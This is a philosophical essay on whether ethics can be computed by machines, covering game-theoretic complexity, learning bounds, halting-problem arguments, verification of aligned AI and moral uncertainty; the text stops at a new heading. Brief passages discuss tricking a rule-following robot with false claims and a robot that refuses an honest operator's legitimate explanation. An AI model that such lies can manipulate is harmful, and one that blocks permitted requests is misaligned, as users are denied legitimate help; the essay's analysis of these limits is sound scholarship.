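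John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, provided players can choose between acts at random. But finding one may be hard even with two players, because the problem is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, but where the obvious method of finding it may take exponentially many steps. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for the hardest problems in the class, including this one.

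Requiring fairness makes the search for an equilibrium harder. Gilboa and Zemel showed in 1989 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a game has an equilibrium in which every player gets at least a given amount, or one in which the total payoff reaches a given amount. Two-player games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss are an exception. A computer can solve them in polynomial time, but they leave no room for mutual benefit.

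Players can avoid much of this difficulty if they have a shared signal. Suppose two drivers meet at a narrow bridge. If one goes and the other waits, the first gets 4 and the second gets 2. If both wait, they get nothing, and if both go, they crash and lose 10 each. In the Nash equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each driver goes with a probability of one quarter. They crash one time in 16, and each gets 0.5 on average. With a traffic light that gives each driver priority half the time, neither gains by ignoring it, and each gets 3 on average.

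A traffic light creates a correlated equilibrium, in which nobody can expect to gain by disobeying their signal. A computer can find such an equilibrium in polynomial time for any number of players if it has the full table of payoffs. When a game has many players and the computer has only a short description of it, finding the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard in nearly every class of games researchers have examined.

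As a practical alternative to calculating the right rule from scratch, Stenseke recommends designing institutions under which good behavior is easy to find. But someone still has to set up these institutions, such as traffic lights, and persuade people to trust them.

The equilibrium results don't show that the Golden Rule is intractable, because a rule can pass the test of universalisation without being an equilibrium. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each of the two players does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so mutual betrayal is the only equilibrium. But both do better if both cooperate than if both betray, so someone who asks "what if everyone did this?" would choose cooperation. If all players are in the same position, answering that question requires checking only one outcome for each possible act.

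The results matter more for theories in the tradition of Thomas Hobbes, which justify moral rules by showing that self-interested people would keep them. Even there, less computing power can lead to better behavior. If perfectly rational players know exactly how many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma they will play, they reason backwards from the last round and betray each other from the start. Neyman showed in 1985 that cooperation can be an equilibrium if the players have too little memory to count the rounds.

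### How many examples a learner needs

Instead of writing rules, engineers can show a machine cases with the right verdicts attached and let it look for a pattern. This moves much of the effort from the moment of decision to the training beforehand. The question is then how many examples the machine needs, and computer scientists have a formula for a simple version of the problem:

*n* = (1/ε) ln(|*H*|/δ)

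Here *H* is the set of rules the learner can choose from, and |*H*| is the number of rules in it. The error rate ε (epsilon) is the share of future cases that the learned rule may get wrong, δ (delta) is the acceptable chance that the rule will exceed that error rate, and ln is the natural logarithm. With *n* randomly chosen examples, a learner that picks any rule in *H* that fits all of them will meet both targets.

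In the formula's derivation, a rule is bad if it gets more than a share ε of cases wrong. A bad rule fits one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, so it fits *n* of them with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−ε*n*). The chance that at least one bad rule in *H* fits all the examples is therefore at most |*H*| × e^(−ε*n*). Setting this equal to δ and solving for *n* gives the formula.

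Suppose 20 yes-or-no features describe each engineering case, such as whether the client has asked for secrecy and whether anyone is in danger. The learner may be wrong in up to 5% of cases, and it may miss that target up to 5% of the time, so ε = δ = 0.05. Suppose also that the right rule is a conjunction, a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "speak up if people are in danger, the client refuses to act and nobody has told the authorities". A conjunction can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent or leave it out, so there are 3²⁰ possible conjunctions, or about 3.5 billion. The formula gives 20 × ln(3²⁰/0.05) = 499.4, so 500 examples are enough.

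If the rule can be any Boolean function, meaning any assignment of yes or no to the 1,048,576 possible cases, the formula gives about 14.5 million examples. The table also shows two rule sets of other sizes.

| Form of the rule | Candidate rules | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Any pattern in 3 of the 20 features | at most 291,840 | 312 |
| A simple conjunction | about 3.5 billion | 500 |
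| Any pattern in 10 of the 20 features | at most about 3 × 10³¹³ | about 14,500 |
| Any Boolean function | 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ | about 14.5 million |

The last figure is larger than the number of possible cases because random examples repeat and the formula gives a safe number rather than the smallest one. If all cases were equally common, about 3.1 million random examples would be enough to show the learner 95% of them, but a learner that has to see nearly every case is only memorizing verdicts.

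Particularists often argue that a feature that counts for an act in one case can count against it in another. If moral verdicts had no simpler pattern than that, a learner would face the case in the bottom row of the table. But if only a handful of features matter in a given field, a learner can learn even complicated interactions between them from a few hundred examples.

Having enough examples doesn't guarantee that a computer can find the rule quickly. Conjunctions are easy to learn. The program starts with every feature of the first "speak up" case as a condition and drops any condition that a later "speak up" case doesn't meet. But Pitt and Valiant proved in 1988 that learning rules made of two conjunctions joined by "or" is NP-hard if the learner must state its answer in that form. A learner that may use another form of rule, which covers the same cases, can succeed in polynomial time.

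The formula also assumes that one of the candidate rules fits every verdict perfectly, which is unlikely when people disagree about the verdicts. Without that assumption, the standard bound for coming within five percentage points of the best conjunction is (2/ε²) ln(2|*H*|/δ), or about 20,500 examples instead of 500. The examples must also resemble the cases that the machine will face later. A machine trained only on the opinions of the engineers' Board would get few easy cases.

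The simple formula is a poor guide for large neural networks. A network with a billion adjustable 16-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, for which the formula gives a sample size of about 222 billion examples. Networks of that size often perform well after training on far fewer. Stenseke acknowledges that researchers lack a rigorous explanation for this, so the sample bounds don't show that such networks can't learn ethics.

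### Assumptions that no data can supply

A learner needs some assumption about which patterns to expect. Suppose it has finished training and has to judge three new cases as permitted or forbidden. There are 2³ = 8 possible sets of correct verdicts. Whatever the learner answers, it gets all three verdicts right under one of these sets, two right under three of them, one right under another three, and none right under the remaining one. If all eight sets are equally likely, it gets half the verdicts right on average, no better than tossing a coin.

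This is a small example of the No Free Lunch theorem. Averaged over every possible way the world could be, all learning methods do equally well on cases they haven't seen. That average gives equal weight to every possible pattern of verdicts, including ones where keeping quiet about faulty wiring is wrong on the third floor and fine on the fourth. Nobody thinks morality is like that. A learner that assumes similar cases deserve similar verdicts will do better than chance if the assumption is true, but by the theorem it needs some such assumption.

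Which cases count as similar is partly a moral question. The engineers' Board condemned silence about dangerous defects but favored confidentiality about minor ones. If the designers leave out a feature for how dangerous the defects are, the machine may receive two identical descriptions with contradictory verdicts. It may also learn to treat the tenants' nationality as relevant if the designers include it.

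Stenseke concludes that the central problem of moral machine learning is justifying the moral assumptions that make learning possible, and that the complexity of learning is secondary. This seems right, and it weakens the case for impossibility, because a machine with good assumptions can learn from a manageable number of examples. However, bad assumptions can lead it to learn the wrong rule very efficiently.

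According to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?*, Liwei Jiang of the University of Washington and her colleagues trained Delphi, a program released in 2021, on millions of Americans' moral judgements from five datasets. Delphi gave a verdict on almost any act a user typed in, including acts that no respondent had judged. It replied "It's wrong" to "beat up an ocelot for toys". Human raters approved of 92.1% of its answers, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a general language model of the time.

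The 92.1% figure measures how often the raters agreed with Delphi, and the raters could all share the same prejudice. Delphi judged it okay to tell a Christian that God does not exist but wrong to tell a Muslim the same thing. It also classed becoming a robot as "bad" and becoming a cyborg as "acceptable". Jiang and her colleagues acknowledged that the program could reproduce social biases and that its data mainly reflected English-speaking cultures in the United States. They warned people not to use it for moral advice.

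A broader survey would make Delphi better at predicting what people think, but people can be wrong. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) argue that facts about people's judgements cannot establish what is right without a moral premise. A designer could supply one, such as "machines ought to have our values no matter what", but would then have to justify it. Training on the opinions of professional ethicists doesn't solve the problem either, because experiments have found that irrelevant factors sway ethicists much as they sway other people.

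Kim and colleagues propose using a written moral principle to determine which factual statement must be true for a machine's plan to be ethical. The machine then uses data to check that statement. Each plan says what to do if certain facts hold. For the plan "if a client asks for secrecy, keep quiet about dangerous wiring", the principle might be that an engineer's reasons must still make sense if every engineer acted on them. The machine could then check whether clients would still get what they want from a confidential inspection if all engineers kept quiet.

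This approach avoids inferring what is right from data, but it leaves people with two difficult jobs. One is choosing the principles, and Kim and colleagues say they don't try to defend theirs in the paper. The other is translating each principle into a statement that data can confirm, which again requires deciding what words like "harm" cover.

People now ask general-purpose language models moral questions, as they once asked Delphi. Developers train these models on a vast range of text and then on people's ratings of their answers, and some developers also train them on written principles. GPT-3 scored 52.3% before training on ratings became routine, so its score is a poor guide to how current models answer.

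## The argument from the halting problem

Some writers think machines face a more basic obstacle than poor examples or bad assumptions, because a machine may never finish computing an answer. They rely on Turing's theorem that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops.

It is easy to tell whether many individual programs will stop, but others are very hard to judge. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program that tests these numbers in order and stops at the first exception will stop only if the conjecture is false, so anyone who could tell whether it stops could settle the conjecture.

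Englert, Siebert and Ziegler point out in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) that running a program and waiting can eventually show that it stops, but not that it never will. A checker using this method would wait forever on a program that never stops.

The proof that no cleverer checker exists uses a program that asks about itself:

1. Suppose that some checker always answers correctly.
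2. Use it to build a program called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and asks the checker whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If the checker answers yes, Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the checker answers no, Contrary stops.
4. Now give Contrary its own text. If the checker answers that Contrary will stop, Contrary runs forever. If the checker answers that Contrary will run forever, Contrary stops. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

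### Passamonti's argument

Passamonti applies the theorem to machines that infer their moral principles from examples. In outline, he argues:

1. A moral question asks whether an action has a moral property, such as being wrong, consistently with the agent's prior commitments.
2. A moral agent must always reach a decision on such a question.
3. No "Moral Checking Machine" can certify in advance that an artificial agent will reach a decision, because it would have to solve the halting problem.
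4. Therefore, machines with learned principles are not moral agents.

Passamonti illustrates this with a military drone that has to choose between actions. The drone might compute forever without choosing, and nobody could rule this out beforehand. He assumes that a human operator in the same position would always decide.

The conclusion doesn't follow. The theorem rules out a single checker that can tell whether any given program will stop, but it doesn't rule out a proof that this drone's program will. Passamonti writes that machines cannot determine in advance whether they will find a solution or search forever, but they can in his own example of a decidable problem, finding the primes between 1 and 1,000. A program that tries every smaller divisor of each number has to stop, and another program can confirm this by checking that every loop has a fixed end. Even if nobody had proved that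 a drone would reach a decision, it could still do so on every flight.

Restricting the argument to learned principles weakens it further. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) notes that an ordinary feed-forward neural network always stops, because it has a fixed number of layers and performs a fixed number of operations in each. A program that searches for proofs from written first-order rules may run forever. So if endless computation were the main worry about moral machines, it would be a reason to prefer many learned systems to some rule-based ones.

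A language model produces text piece by piece until it generates an end marker, which it might never do. Melo and colleagues explain that developers guarantee halting by stopping the model after a fixed number of steps. Running the model in a loop so that it can act as an agent removes this guarantee, but a step limit on the whole loop restores it.

The drone's designers could likewise give it a million steps and have it hold its fire if it has not chosen by then. It would always reach a decision, but sometimes a worse one. The limit might interrupt a computation that was about to find a better option, and holding fire might leave the people it was protecting to die.

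Passamonti could reply that a default isn't a moral decision, because no moral reasoning about the case produced it. But designers can choose a default for moral reasons, as people do. A criminal court, for example, still makes a decision when it acquits because the prosecution failed to prove its case.

Passamonti also gives no argument for the premise that the human operator always decides. People put off hard choices until it is too late, and juries sometimes fail to reach a verdict. No one can certify in advance that a particular operator will decide, so by the standard he applies to the drone, the operator isn't a moral agent either. He could justify treating them differently by showing that human reasoning is not a computation, but the halting theorem doesn't show that.

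*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) contains a proof that might seem to supply the missing difference. The proof describes a program that queries an AI system about whether the program has a certain property. If the system answers yes, the program behaves so that it lacks the property. An accurate system therefore cannot answer yes, and because it doesn't, the program has the property. People who trust the system's accuracy can work this out, although the system can never state it.

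But a similar trick works on people. Suppose somebody asks Engineer A, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" He will be wrong whether he answers "yes" or "no". If he stays silent, the correct answer is "no". Any bystander can give that answer, but this doesn't make the bystander a better moral reasoner than Engineer A.

### Getting the right answer

Englert and colleagues had published a stronger argument ten years earlier. In their thought experiment, the machine has to reach the correct decision, not just any decision.

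A known saboteur who claims to have reformed has written software for a railway switch. She hands over the complete code, but a guard suspects that some sequence of signals will make the switch send a trolley into a group of workers. The guard must release her and let her install the software if it is harmless, and keep her in custody if it is malicious. One choice is clearly right, and the code contains all the information needed to determine which.

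Englert and colleagues prove that no robot guard can always make the right choice, even if the software always responds quickly. Given any program P with a fixed input, the saboteur could write software that responds to a signal of *n* bits by running the first *n* steps of P. If P stops within those steps, the software sends the trolley towards the workers. Otherwise it keeps them safe. The software always responds quickly, but some signal will kill the workers if and only if P eventually stops. A robot that could always recognize malicious software could therefore solve the halting problem.

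A time limit on the robot doesn't solve this. If it releases the saboteur when time runs out, it will sometimes free a guilty person, and if it detains her, it will sometimes imprison an innocent one.

The result is still narrower than it may appear. Englert and colleagues do not say whether a human guard would do better. They acknowledge that the hard cases might be rare and contrived, and that an algorithm can judge many programs correctly.

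The proof also needs signals of unlimited length. If the switch accepts only 40-bit signals, the robot can test all 1.1 trillion of them in about 18 minutes at a billion a second. With 100-bit signals, the test would take about 40 trillion years because the number of possible signals grows exponentially with their length, but the problem would still be decidable. In real life, the guard could avoid much of the dilemma by releasing the saboteur and not installing her software.

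Englert and colleagues think the best policy is never to develop lethal autonomous weapons. For intelligent machines in general, they recommend that producers supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. This is compatible with Turing's theorem, because checking a finished proof is much easier than determining whether an arbitrary program is safe. They also worry that governments could cite the theorem to excuse war crimes by their machines as unavoidable errors. This would be a poor excuse, because governments can choose not to deploy a weapon without such a proof.

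### What no general checker can verify

The switch problem resembles a more general result that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns what a program does, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of how a program is written. For example, an algorithm can easily check whether a program's description has at most 100 states, as Gumbau Mezquita notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026).

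The theorem covers moral properties of behavior. Suppose a firm wants a checker that approves advice programs only if they never tell an engineer to keep quiet about a deadly danger. Someone could write an adviser that answers every question by running an arbitrary program P and then, if P stops, recommending silence. This adviser is safe only if P never stops. A checker that judged every adviser correctly would therefore solve the halting problem.

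So part of the impossibility claim holds, since no general procedure can verify the moral behavior of every possible program. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) applies the point to "aligned" AI systems, meaning systems that behave as people intend, and concludes that automatic verification can never give total guarantees. This is a serious problem for a regulator who promises to certify any program submitted.

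The halting problem matters less to a developer who wants to certify one machine and can choose its design. For example, *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes a project in which researchers obtained guarantees about the ethical decisions in an autonomous aircraft's plans. They used model checking, a technique that systematically examines the states a model of a system can reach. Melo and colleagues suggest building AI systems from components with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties.

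Melo and colleagues also describe a filter for any system that is certain to halt. A separate program judges each output and replaces unacceptable ones with a default that it has already approved. The rest of the system then doesn't have to be verified, although the default may be less useful than the output it replaces. Somebody still has to write the judging program, which for moral advice means specifying which answers are acceptable. Melo and colleagues recognize this as the main practical difficulty, which is unrelated to halting.

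Gumbau Mezquita objects that certifying a finite machine isn't enough if it can rewrite itself, since it may later become a different machine. He proves that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether a safety property will still hold after the next change. However, designers could allow only changes that come with a checked proof that they preserve the property. Gumbau Mezquita thinks such restrictions sacrifice generality, speed or exactness. The sacrifice seems small for a program that advises engineers, because such a program has little need to rewrite itself without limits.

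Verification can also be impractical even when it is decidable. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. For one type of transformer, the design behind most language models, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. These are worst-case results, and the paper acknowledges that they don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

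### Can a machine make itself ethical?

Luca Rivelli, a philosopher at the University of Padua, makes a different impossibility argument, about where a machine's ethics comes from. In *AIMED* (Rivelli, 2025), a proposal for AI-assisted ethical deliberation, he claims that it is "logically and computationally impossible" for an AI to build itself into an ethical subject. He set out the supporting argument, which he calls the Ethical No-Free-Lunch Principle, in the proceedings of IACAP/AISB's *Joint Conference on Philosophy of Computing and AI* (2025). The argument has three premises, and he thinks any one of them would be enough to show that machines need human moral choices.

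Like Kim and colleagues, Rivelli starts from David Hume's point that facts alone cannot establish what is right. He argues that this applies even to a machine trained on books about ethics. To the machine, "lying is wrong" is a pattern in text, and the books defend conflicting theories. Nothing in the data determines which theory the machine should follow, so people have to choose.

But Hume's point is about justification. Data alone cannot prove a moral view correct, but this does not rule out training a machine that holds a moral view and acts on it. A philosopher who reads the same books can't conclude that a theory is right just because the books contain it, either. Children also learn much of their morality from what people around them do and say, and nobody infers from this that they can't become ethical subjects.

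Rivelli's next premise is the No Free Lunch theorem. He argues that in ethics people must choose the assumptions that learning requires, and that these choices are moral. To show how technical settings can have moral effects, he imagines a hospital program that labels patients high-risk only if it estimates their risk at 80% or more. This high threshold avoids false alarms, but the program will miss more patients whose early symptoms are subtle.

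He is right that choosing the threshold is partly a moral decision. But the theorem implies only that a learner needs some assumptions, not that a person must choose them. Human learners also have assumptions, many of which come from evolution rather than anyone's choice.

The last premise is that a gap separates abstract norms from action in a particular situation. Rivelli argues that closing it requires judgement and attention to the claims of everyone involved, and that those involved must be human because ethics is for humans. He admits that this premise is weaker than the others, since machines that learn continuously from their surroundings might partly close the gap. Being affected by a decision is also different from supplying the ethics behind it. Engineer A ought to consider what the tenants want, but that doesn't mean they made him an ethical subject.

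None of the premises shows that ethics is uncomputable in Turing's sense. The only mathematical premise concerns average performance over all possible problems, and it doesn't identify any task that no algorithm can perform. The milder conclusion in the proceedings is that human choices enter at some stage and that people should keep the final authority over machine ethics. The claim about human choices is well supported for present systems, and it means developers cannot credibly say that data alone determined their machine's values. The claim about authority needs a separate argument, because people can build a system without being the best judges of what it should do.

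In *AIMED*, Rivelli replies to critics by reducing the principle to the claim that only humans can take responsibility for a moral judgement. This claim doesn't depend on the limits of learning or computation, because someone could accept it even if machines could learn ethics perfectly.

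## Missing facts, conflicting values and no agreed answer

Engineer A's problem isn't specified precisely enough for results about complexity and learning to apply. He has to work out which facts about the building matter, guess at effects nobody can trace, and weigh a breach of trust against a risk of electrocution, all without a moral theory that everyone accepts. A machine could fail at any of these tasks before it begins to compute, but Engineer A could fail at them too. If people fail just as often, these difficulties are a poor reason to prefer human judgement to a machine's.

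### Which facts matter

In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs describes a robot, M1, whose only moral rule is that it must not knock down a tower of soda cans that its operator doesn't own. The operator owns every tower in the room except the red one. When he orders M1 to knock down the red tower, it refuses. He then steers M1 until it faces the tower and orders it to go straight, and it drives into the cans.

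M1 failed because it could not infer that driving forward would topple the cans. The rule was not at fault, and checking a command against it takes almost no computation. A programmer can add the missing inference, but next time the red tower may be hidden behind another one, or a neighboring tower may fall onto it. Each new ability, such as throwing things or repainting towers, creates new ways to break the rule, and nobody can list them all in advance.

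Giving a machine more knowledge can cause the opposite problem, because it then has more irrelevant facts to sort through. In a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which Briggs takes as his model, one robot fails because it overlooks a basic side effect of its action. Its successor looks for side effects but wastes its time on irrelevant ones. The last robot fails because it is too busy identifying and ignoring irrelevant inferences. The frame problem, in this broad sense, is how to find the facts relevant to a decision without first going through all the irrelevant ones.

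Dishonest operators add to the difficulty. Briggs imagines a robot that accepts whatever its operator says, so the operator can trick it by claiming that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green. An improved robot relies on its own sensors, but the operator can still trick it by claiming that the owner has given him the tower. A third version stops accepting claims from anyone who has ordered something unethical. The operator can't trick this one, but it is useless to an honest person who forgot which tower was whose, because it won't accept the explanation.

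Briggs writes that nothing in principle prevents a solution to this problem, though it may be far off. People evidently solve it well enough to get by, as Engineer A did when he saw that the wiring mattered although his client had hired him to check the structure. Language models have also weakened the objection since Briggs wrote, because they learn from text much of the everyday knowledge that programmers once had to enter by hand. They can still miss a fact that nobody mentions, and people still trick them by lying about who they are and what they want. But con artists trick people in the same way, so the human advantage is one of degree.

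The particularists' objection is more fundamental than the frame problem. PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism* quotes Jonathan Dancy, the leading particularist, as holding that moral judgement "in no way depends on" a supply of moral principles. Pleasure often counts in favor of an act, but in one of Dancy's examples, found in Harvard lecture notes, Little Joe squishes worms for fun and his pleasure counts against it. Whether a fact is a reason at all can also depend on other facts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark is funny is a reason to make it if the audience will appreciate it, but may be no reason if the remark is also offensive.

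Generalists, who defend moral principles, reply that reasons can vary with context in a regular way. The rule about Little Joe might be that pleasure counts in favor of an act unless it is pleasure in hurting something. If only finitely many facts can serve as reasons, and only finitely many others can cancel or reverse them, a program could in principle store the whole pattern. Some add that nobody could learn to judge new cases reliably unless morality had such a pattern.

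Particularists can deny that any finite formula leads from the reasons in a case to the verdict. Selim Berker, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, thinks their view commits them to denying this and also leaves them unable to explain what a reason is. A program is a finite formula, so if they are right, no program gives the correct verdict in every case.

But people have finite brains, and Dancy thinks they judge well without principles. A review of *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes him as saying that we can rely on people "by and large" to do what is right. A machine that learns from cases might meet that standard too, since it doesn't need stated principles either. Particularism is therefore a serious objection to machines that follow written moral rules, but a much weaker one to machines that learn from examples.

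### Effects that nobody can foresee

Even a machine that found every relevant fact about the present would know little about the distant future. The philosopher James Lenman argues that this kind of ignorance refutes consequentialism. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out his argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Many acts affect which people will later exist, and so affect everything those people go on to do.
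2. The foreseeable consequences of such acts are a tiny part of their actual consequences, and nobody can trace the rest.
3. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, people can hardly ever know whether an important act is right.
4. A consequentialist therefore can't know whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust.
5. But people do know that he acted wrongly, so consequentialism is false.

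Trivial acts have such effects too. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, imagines stopping to help an old lady across the road. This delays other travellers by a few seconds, which changes when some of them conceive a child, and therefore which child they have. Greaves rejects the idea that the later effects cancel out. Suppose that helping is worth one unit of good, and that 10,000 later effects each add or subtract one unit at random. On average, the later effects will produce a net gain or loss of about 80 units. The chance that helping turns out better than walking past is only about 50.4%.

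Greaves replies that people can act on expected consequences instead of actual ones. Helping the lady could lead to the birth of a dictator, but so could walking past her, and nobody has a reason to think either act more likely to do so. The actual effects don't cancel, but these possibilities do cancel in the calculation of expected value, so the expected benefit of helping is still one unit. If this is right, a machine's task is easier, because a program can leave out all 10,000 later effects.

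The reply needs some version of the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favors none of them. Lenman rejects the principle, and without restrictions it gives contradictory probabilities. Suppose someone takes a book of unknown color from a shelf. The chance that it is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are red and nine other colors. Greaves concedes that nobody yet knows how to restrict the principle correctly. But she points out that medical statistics relies on something like it, and she thinks it clearly applies to the old lady.

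Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, considers her condition too strict because the probabilities don't balance exactly. Helping the lady, for example, makes it more likely that you will one day fall in love with her son. He would require only that we have no reason to expect one act's unforeseeable effects to be much better than the other's.

Greaves worries more about choices in which people have good reasons to expect both good and bad remote effects and can't tell how to weigh those reasons. Her example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. The standard estimate counts the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But saving children also changes the size of the population, which could have effects larger than the direct benefit. There are reasonable arguments both that these effects would be good and that they would be bad, and the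 arguments are too different in character for anyone to assume that they balance.

An agent can represent this kind of doubt with a range of probabilities. Suppose that the direct benefit of a donation is worth 1, the later effects are worth either +3 or −3, and keeping the money is worth 0. If the chance of good later effects is *p*, the expected value of donating is 1 + 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 2. Donating is therefore better than keeping the money at *p* = 0.7, where it is worth 2.2, but worse at *p* = 0.2, where it is worth −0.8. If the evidence doesn't favor any value of *p* between 0.2 and 0.7, the agent needs a rule for choosing based on the whole range.

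Greaves compares several such rules. A liberal one permits an act unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range, so it permits both donating and keeping the money. A restrictive one permits an act only if no alternative is better at any probability in the range, so it permits neither. A program could apply either rule quickly, but choosing between them is hard, and a charity's trustees face that choice as much as a machine does.

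Philosophers disagree about how much of this difficulty remains. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects Greaves's distinction between the two kinds of case and concludes that the problem is worse than she believes. Friederich argues that cluelessness poses no problem in principle for people trying to do good in the near term.

Giving up consequentialism doesn't fully solve the problem, because any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight. Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, also thinks that such problems soon spread to other theories. But the MIT notes contain a reply that helps both people and machines: a human life does not become less valuable because other lives are also at stake. The danger to the tenants gives Engineer A a reason to speak up, whatever effects his letter has in the distant future.

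### Values without a common scale

Even if Engineer A knew every fact and probability, he would still have to compare safety with confidentiality. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two comparable things can be "on a par", a fourth relation beyond the three usually assumed: better, worse and equally good. Her examples of hard comparisons include a career in accounting and one in skydiving, and a duty to keep promises and a requirement not to cause unnecessary pain.

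*Parity of Value* (2007) sets out her small-improvement argument, with the creative genius of Mozart and Michelangelo as the example. Applied to the two careers, it runs:

1. For a certain person, accounting is neither better nor worse than skydiving.
2. Accounting with an extra £500 a year is better than accounting without it.
3. Accounting with the extra £500 is still not better than skydiving.
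4. If accounting and skydiving were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. So they are not equally good.
5. Therefore none of the three usual relations holds between them.

The same can be true of duties. Suppose a nurse has promised to sit with a frightened patient but could leave to relieve another patient's pain, and she thinks neither act is better. If leaving would spare the other patient one more minute of pain, leaving becomes slightly better than before, but not necessarily better than keeping the promise.

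The argument is a problem for any machine that maximises, because such a machine gives each option a number. Neither career is better, so both must get the same number, say 50. Accounting with the raise is better than accounting, so it must get more, say 51. But then it also scores higher than skydiving, which contradicts step 3, and no other numbers would avoid this. Maximising requires a complete ranking, in which every option is better than, worse than or equal to every other, and if Chang is right, some sets of options have no such ranking.

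Giving each option a range of scores doesn't solve the problem. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that ranges can't represent options that are on a par, and the careers example shows why. Suppose one option beats another only if its lowest score is above the other's highest. Accounting with a raise beats plain accounting, so its lowest score is above plain accounting's highest. It doesn't beat skydiving, so its lowest score is no higher than skydiving's highest. Skydiving's highest score is therefore above plain accounting's highest. But skydiving with a raise beats skydiving and doesn't beat plain accounting, so the same reasoning puts plain accounting's highest score above skydiving's highest, which is a contradiction.

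Critics of the small-improvement argument reply that "better" may be vague. In a later paper, Chang accepts that the argument alone doesn't rule out vagueness, and she uses further arguments to rule it out. The dispute makes little difference to a programmer, who can't get a precise number from a vague comparison either.

A more useful reply is that an agent can choose sensibly without a complete ranking. A program can score careers separately for pay and excitement, and count one career as better than another only if it scores higher on at least one and lower on neither. It can then compare the options in pairs and drop any that another one beats. For 20 options, this takes 190 comparisons. Given accounting, accounting with a raise, and skydiving, it would drop only accounting without the raise. If it has to act, it can pick either of the other two, as a person would eventually have to do.

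The program needs to remember its earlier choices. Someone with the better-paid accounting job could swap it for skydiving, since neither is better than the other, and then, for the same reason, swap skydiving for the worse-paid accounting job. Each swap looks permissible, but together they leave the person £500 a year worse off. People can make the same mistake, but a machine can keep better records.

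So a moral choice can still be computed without a common scale, but the output is a list of acts that no other option beats rather than one best act. The list may include both telling the city and keeping quiet, in which case Engineer A has learned only which of his other options to rule out.

### Uncertainty about the theory

Engineer A may also doubt which moral theory is correct. This is moral uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which moral claims or theories are true, as opposed to uncertainty about facts. One proposal handles it much as an expected-value calculation handles risk. Each theory gives an act a score, its choiceworthiness, for how strongly the theory favors the act. The agent multiplies each score by its credence in the theory, which is how probable it thinks the theory is, and adds up the results:

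EC(*a*) = *C*(*T*₁) × *CW*₁(*a*) + *C*(*T*₂) × *CW*₂(*a*) + …

Here EC(*a*) is the expected choiceworthiness of act *a*, *C*(*T*₁) is the credence in the first theory, and *CW*₁(*a*) is the act's score under that theory.

Suppose Engineer A has a credence of 0.7 in a theory that puts safety first. It scores telling the city (act A) at 10 and keeping quiet (act B) at 0. He has a credence of 0.3 in a theory that puts confidentiality first, which scores A at 0 and B at 10*k*. The number *k* converts the second theory's units into those of the first. Then:

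EC(A) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

EC(B) = 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10*k* = 3*k*

Keeping quiet wins only if 3*k* is more than 7, which means that *k* must exceed 7/3, or about 2.33.

| Value of *k* | Tell the city (A) | Keep quiet (B) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 | Tell the city |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | Tell the city |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | Keep quiet |
| 10 | 7 | 30 | Keep quiet |

Neither theory determines *k*. Doubling all of a theory's scores would not change which acts it recommends, so the size of the numbers has no meaning within the theory. Adding scores from two theories is like adding bank balances in different currencies without an exchange rate.

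Engineer A could set *k* to 1 so that each theory's scores run from 0 to 10. But this adds a further moral assumption, that the stakes in his case are equally high under both theories. If a theory treats a breach of confidence as infinitely bad, it will outweigh the other theory at any credence above zero.

He could avoid *k* by following the theory he thinks most probable, but then the advice depends on how he counts theories. If he divides the safety theory into three versions that differ in small details, each gets a credence of about 0.23. The confidentiality theory, at 0.3, is now the most probable, so he should keep quiet, although his moral views haven't changed.

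A machine can easily do the arithmetic, and it could show Engineer A the threshold of 7/3 so he knows what he would have to believe to justify silence. But more computing power won't supply the exchange rate, and a human ethicist doesn't have it either.

No neutral test can settle which ethical theory is right. Zenil (2018), in *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches*, points out that anyone who evaluates an ethical framework from outside must use another framework. He thinks people can still check a framework for internal contradictions. That can eliminate some bad theories, but two consistent theories may still disagree about Engineer A.

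### Testing a machine without an answer key

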